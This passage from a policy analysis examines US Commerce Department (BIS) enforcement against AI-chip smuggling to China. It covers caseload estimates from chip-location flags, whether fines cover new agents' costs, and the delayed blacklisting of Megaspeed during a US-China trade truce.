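### An example with 200 groups of flags a year

The 600 flagged chips in Shenzhen are one case, because they came from one order, went to one data centre and probably left together. An investigator would ask for one set of invoices and one set of gate logs. If location software flagged 200 such groups a year, they would contain 120,000 chips. With 150 to 200 agents, BIS would give each agent 600 to 800 new files a year if it opened one for every chip, but only 1 to 1.3 if it opened one for every group.

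That adds little to 26 cases and 19 leads, but cases stay open for a long time. If each one lasted three years, every agent would eventually have three or four more cases open at once, increasing the caseload by 12 to 15 percent.

Most flags should not become full cases, though. The next table shows how the 200 groups move through the responses. All its numbers are invented, including the staff time. For example, a desk review takes one person a week, and a criminal case takes two agents working for a year, with some help from a technical witness.

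| Step | Groups that reach it | Working days for each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review of records | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Site visit | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Blacklisting | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Civil settlement | 10 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Criminal case | 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| **Total** | | | **6,500** |

At 220 working days a year, 6,500 days is a year's work for about 30 people, equal to 15 to 20 percent of BIS's agents, though analysts and lawyers would do some of it. Checking all 200 groups and visiting half of the sites would take seven people. The 15 groups that end in a settlement or a criminal case take more than 60 percent of the time, so the workload depends much more on how many cases BIS decides to punish than on how many flags it receives. Another 15 such cases would add as much work as reviewing another 500 groups.

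There may be more than 200 groups. The research organisation Epoch estimated that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. At 600 chips per group, that is roughly 240 to 1,330 groups a year, or up to nine new cases a year for each agent. The caseload would be lower in practice because software would miss many groups and some groups would belong to the same case. For example, at the Shenzhen group's price, the $510 million of servers in the New York case would make about 23 groups but need only one investigation.

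Wrong flags are harder to group into cases. In the earlier example with 600 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, the 600 are a single case, but the 100 could come from as many as 100 different sites, and staff would have to rule out each one. BIS could wait to open a file until several chips from the same order appear to have moved. It would then miss small thefts, but that seems acceptable when agents already have more work than they can finish.

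### Whether flags save work or add to it

People who want more location checks argue that an overworked agency gains most from them. If one data centre in 50 has lost chips, an inspector who picks sites at random would need about 50 visits to find one. If location checks flag groups of chips and half of those flags are correct, the inspector would need about two. Both rates are invented, but the advantage remains large under most plausible figures, and it matters a great deal to a region with one officer.

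Flags can also help agents close cases. An agent with a tip that a Malaysian company has sold its servers could check the location reports, see quick replies from Malaysia every day, and move on without a visit. Dorsey makes a similar argument for data tools that would shorten analysts' research and alert them to suspicious export patterns. She notes that BIS still relies on computer systems developed in 2006 and 2008, so it might struggle to match flags with its licence records.

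Sceptics answer that BIS already fails to follow up on what it finds. A former Commerce employee told CBS News that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that directors took no action. In such a case, a location flag would have duplicated what the officers had already reported. Ignored flags can also do harm. The five-year limit on bringing a case keeps running while a report waits, and sellers who report a problem and hear nothing back have less reason to report the next one.

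The sceptics' best example is about managers who allegedly would not act, which more staff would not fix. On capacity alone, the argument for flags is stronger. An agent who has 45 cases and leads and cannot pursue them all already has to drop some. A flag with 75 serial numbers and a date is better than most anonymous tips, so the agent should pursue it first and drop a weaker lead. Some responses also take very little of BIS's time. Officials can order a supplier to seek a licence before its next shipment, and Nvidia can refuse repairs without involving BIS, unless it needs permission for something.

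BIS has too few enforcement staff to treat every flag as the start of a prosecution. Five criminal cases a year is already a lot for an agency of its size. Prosecutors have brought at least five over AI chips since late 2025, and they had help from larger agencies.

### Whether fines pay for the staff

According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), the request for 290 agents and 23 support staff comes to nearly $152 million. The Commerce Secretary told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves because BIS would collect "way, way more revenue" in fines.

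Recent totals seem to support him. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. By July 2026 its administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025, though he did not give the amount. Peters reported $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties for fiscal year 2025, along with more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Congress had given his enforcement unit $87 million that year, so penalties alone were about 2.2 times its budget.

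The totals were much lower in fiscal 2024, when BIS imposed just over $6.5 million in civil penalties and helped win nearly $5 million in criminal fines, about 13 percent of what the enforcement unit cost. The number of agents cannot have changed enough in a year to explain the jump, which came from a few very large settlements. Cadence's $95 million penalty equals about half of the fiscal 2025 total, and the $252 million from Applied Materials could account for most or all of the rise in 2026.

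BIS says each agent has brought in an average of more than $3.3 million a year since 2012. At that rate, new agents would bring in about six times what they cost. But the average includes $1.19 billion from ZTE and $300 million from Seagate. In fiscal 2024, agents brought in about $77,000 each, or roughly 15 percent of a new agent's cost. Extra agents would probably bring in less than the average, since BIS presumably pursues its most valuable cases first.

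Chip smuggling is also a poor source of fines because the small brokers in the AI chip cases, unlike Cadence or Applied Materials, may have little money left to pay them. If BIS could collect the maximum of $45 million in a case like Shenzhen, four such cases a year would cover the $152 million. In an ordinary case, the starting point for the fine is at most $22.5 million, so BIS would need seven a year, each against a company able to pay. Forfeiture is more promising because agents can seize goods and cash, as they did in the Texas investigation.

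Relying on fines could push BIS towards the wrong cases. A manager who had to show a profit would pursue a solvent manufacturer that had made a licensing mistake instead of a shell company that had sent thousands of chips to Shenzhen. Lutnick could make a better argument by citing the value of stopping the chips, which does not depend on whether the smuggler can pay. Fines also generally go to the Treasury, so BIS cannot use them to hire staff until Congress appropriates the money.

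## Whether officials use their powers during trade talks

Extra agents help only if senior officials act on what the agents find. Some critics of BIS believe that officials hold back on enforcement while the US is negotiating with China. If they are right, new laws and staff would change little. The best available test is the Megaspeed case, in which BIS had the legal power to blacklist the company and enough staff to inspect it, but did not list it until about 17 months after the inspection.

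### The Megaspeed investigation

The Department of Justice (2026) published the fullest official account, a joint statement with the Commerce Department, on 17 November. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after finding suspicious activity through what it called "proactive monitoring" for diverted chips. Nvidia only introduced its location software in 2025, so the case did not begin with a chip reporting its location.

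Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The two departments did not say when the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times account of events in August 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed to say that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official, Kessler told them to keep working by the book. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

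On 23 November 2026 BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six companies linked to it in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not state which chips, if any, had reached unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

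Megaspeed says that its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate internally, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba calls the listing of its subsidiary Apex "erroneous". Apex's known link to Megaspeed is a 2024 loan to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which pledged its entire business as collateral, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. If it had defaulted, Apex might have had a claim on its servers. That could explain why BIS saw a risk, but BIS has not given this reason, and a loan is not evidence that chips moved.

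Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang by early December. The joint statement cites 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations but does not connect any of them to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in the case in recent weeks, and that such investigations can end without charges.

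Singapore's police have not brought charges either. They investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

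### Thirteen months without a new listing

BIS left other companies besides Megaspeed off the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 26 organisations and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates on 8 October 2025. The agency then added nobody until 23 November 2026. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. It did so to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The government has not announced this as a policy.

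The pause began shortly before a trade truce in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. The Affiliates Rule would have extended blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The suspension started on 10 November 2025, the same day BIS removed one Chinese company from the Entity List. BIS said new information showed the company was not a significant risk.

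Both governments extended their suspensions a year later. On 9 November 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend export controls on 16 US organisations for another two months, and said that this carried out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS moved the Affiliates Rule's return to 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires, but gave no substantive reason, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

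Neither government stopped acting against the other side's companies altogether:

| | Suspended or held back | Went ahead during the truce |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Affiliates Rule, and all Entity List additions until 23 November 2026 | The $252 million settlement over sales to SMIC, prosecutions of chip smugglers, the November licence rule, and the Megaspeed listing |
| China | Rare-earth restrictions, and export controls on 16 US organisations | Export controls on ten more US organisations in June 2026, and an order against complying with US sanctions on five refineries |

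The United States continued to punish people and companies it could reach in its own courts, but it mostly stopped publicly naming foreign companies, as it does when it adds them to the Entity List. If the 75 servers in the Shenzhen example had turned up in early 2026, BIS could still have fined the reseller, and Nvidia could still have refused repairs. The government would probably have had to delay blacklisting the Malaysian data centre, and would have been even less likely to blacklist the buyer in Shenzhen.

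### Explanations for the 17 months

Secrecy might explain a few months of the delay in 2025, but it is a poor explanation for all 17 months that BIS took to blacklist Megaspeed. Prosecutors often don't want a suspect to learn how much they know, and the Justice Department reportedly asked Commerce to pause its inquiry, though it isn't clear whether that request covered a blacklisting. But Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, also asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to investigate the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open when BIS listed Megaspeed.

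The evidence is thin. Singapore's police could not establish that Alice Huang had committed an offence, and US prosecutors have charged nobody. Poor cooperation may have been partly to blame. Two people familiar with the case said Washington gave Singapore limited help in tracing server shipments, although Singapore held Huang's passport for eight months while it waited, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

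Weak evidence explains the lack of charges better than it explains the late listing, because BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk before listing it. By the end of June 2025, BIS had requested Nvidia's sales records, visited the site and questioned the chief executive. It may have learned more since then, but it has not published any new evidence.

Other departments also seem to have thought the evidence was good enough. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The committee that decides on listings has five members when the Treasury takes part, so these three could have outvoted Commerce and Energy. But the committee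 votes only after Commerce, as its chair, circulates a proposal. Bessent may have meant this when he said that "Commerce has the pen", as quoted in Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). He had an obvious reason to blame another department during a scandal, and it isn't clear whether any of the three departments made a formal proposal. Commerce has not explained the delay.

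The trade truce could explain why BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List for most of the period after the site check, but not for the first few months. Between the site check and 8 October 2025, BIS added 58 organisations in two rounds, including one in Singapore, but not Megaspeed. It listed nobody after that, so Megaspeed's absence in this longer period needs no separate explanation. The reported decisions on DeepSeek and CXMT make the truce the best explanation for why BIS stopped listing organisations.

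BIS still listed Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary when the truce had about seven weeks left to run. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, so listing it challenged Beijing less directly than listing DeepSeek would have, although Cotton described Megaspeed as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

**Company influence.** Some officials saw Teter's emails as a breach of procedure that could taint the case, according to Stanciuc's summary. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. CBS's sources claimed more broadly that Lutnick and other senior officials interfered in Nvidia cases, which Lutnick's spokesman denies.

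The New York Times also reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chips. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run, will run a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre is due to open in 2027 and is expected to serve a Chinese technology company. The client relationship doesn't show that Lutnick acted on the firm's behalf, and none of this reporting links the data centre to the Megaspeed delay.

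The claim that Nvidia delayed the listing has another problem. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list 17 months earlier, so it should have had little to lose from a listing. Chris McGuire, an export control official in the Biden administration who is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says Megaspeed kept buying chips anyway. He has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. If it did not, Nvidia may have had more to lose.

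Influence remains an allegation, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry into it. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche says Nvidia is cooperating and is not a target of the criminal investigation, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

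The most visible change in November 2026 was the publicity. Early that month, news reports drew attention to a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. The Justice Department is examining the relationship as part of an espionage inquiry. Blanche has said that investigators have not concluded that she was a spy, and China rejects the accusation. Senators from both parties then demanded to know why Megaspeed was not on the list, and BIS added the company ten days after Bessent's complaint.

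The November licence rule also came out during those weeks. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, according to MeriTalk, so the initiative seems to have come from outside the agency. Together these events suggest that BIS could have listed Megaspeed much earlier, and that its leaders listed it when further delay would have embarrassed them more.

McGuire thinks that BIS held back even then. The entries for Megaspeed and the other six companies lack a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends US rules to more of the foreign-made goods that a listed company might buy. BIS had previously given it to Chinese companies listed over their access to advanced AI chips. McGuire suggests that BIS left it out either by mistake or to narrow the restrictions. He argues that Megaspeed can still get Nvidia's chips as a result, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.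 Tom's Hardware disagrees, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers those chips. The omission therefore matters mainly for less powerful foreign-made chips.

### The case for restraint

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets inside electric motors, missiles and many industrial machines. When it restricted exports in April 2025, manufacturers ran short within weeks, and Ford shut a Chicago plant for about a week in May. A blacklisting that restarted this dispute could harm American industry more than a few thousand smuggled chips would.

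Suspending the Affiliates Rule is a reasonable concession to offer China. The rule would have affected a very large number of companies at once, many of which had done nothing wrong and were covered only because they had a listed owner. BIS can reinstate the rule, and China's concessions are also temporary, so each side can resume its restrictions if the other breaks the deal.

Restraint also makes it easier to negotiate with China on other issues. The 2025 agreement covered China's exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl and its purchases of American soybeans, and officials who want further agreements need Beijing to keep talking. Waiting a few months to blacklist a company may also do little harm if its main supplier has already stopped selling to it. Officials can meanwhile warn other suppliers privately, which is much less provocative than a public listing.

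### The case against restraint

The strongest argument against holding back is that the published exchange covered the Affiliates Rule, not listings of individual companies. If BIS stopped those listings as well, it gave China more than the published exchange required. There may have been a private understanding, but no official has confirmed one. China, however, put ten more American organisations under export controls in June 2026, as Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* describes. The truce survived, which suggests that it could also have survived a few American listings.

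A delay of several months could matter far more with a company that orders chips on a large scale than with a broker who places one order. Reuters found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the China controls. At the $300,000 per eight-chip server used in the Shenzhen example, that would buy about 44,000 servers with 355,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, because some of the money may have gone to networking equipment, and a contract doesn't prove that the chips arrived or that anyone diverted them.

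The suspension of the Affiliates Rule weakened the Megaspeed listing. BIS had to name the related companies one by one, and any subsidiary it missed could still buy ordinary American parts.

Holding back also affects what smugglers and Chinese negotiators expect. A reseller in Singapore who saw no new listings for 13 months would reasonably have worried less about getting caught. Negotiators in Beijing who learn that the United States will give up enforcement in a deal have a reason to ask for more such concessions each time the truce comes up for renewal.

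There is a fairly good case for suspending a broad new rule in exchange for rare earths, but a much weaker one for delaying the listing of a single suspected smuggler, especially one outside China. Officials who think a particular listing would endanger an agreement should have to decide explicitly to delay it and give a reason, at least in private to Congress.

### Making it harder to wait

Before BIS listed Megaspeed, Senator Ricketts proposed the MEGA Act, which would have restricted sales to the company immediately and given Commerce 30 days to decide on a listing. The bill covered only Megaspeed, which was already well known, so it would not restrict sales to the next such company, which senators may not have heard of.

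A more general fix would be to require Commerce to circulate any member department's proposal within a set time, such as ten days. As chair, Commerce could then no longer avoid the existing 30-day limit on the vote by holding back a proposal. If Treasury, State and Defense agreed that a company was dangerous, they could list it over Commerce's objection. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the President, so he could still block the listing for the sake of trade talks, but he would have to make that decision himself and the other departments would know about it.
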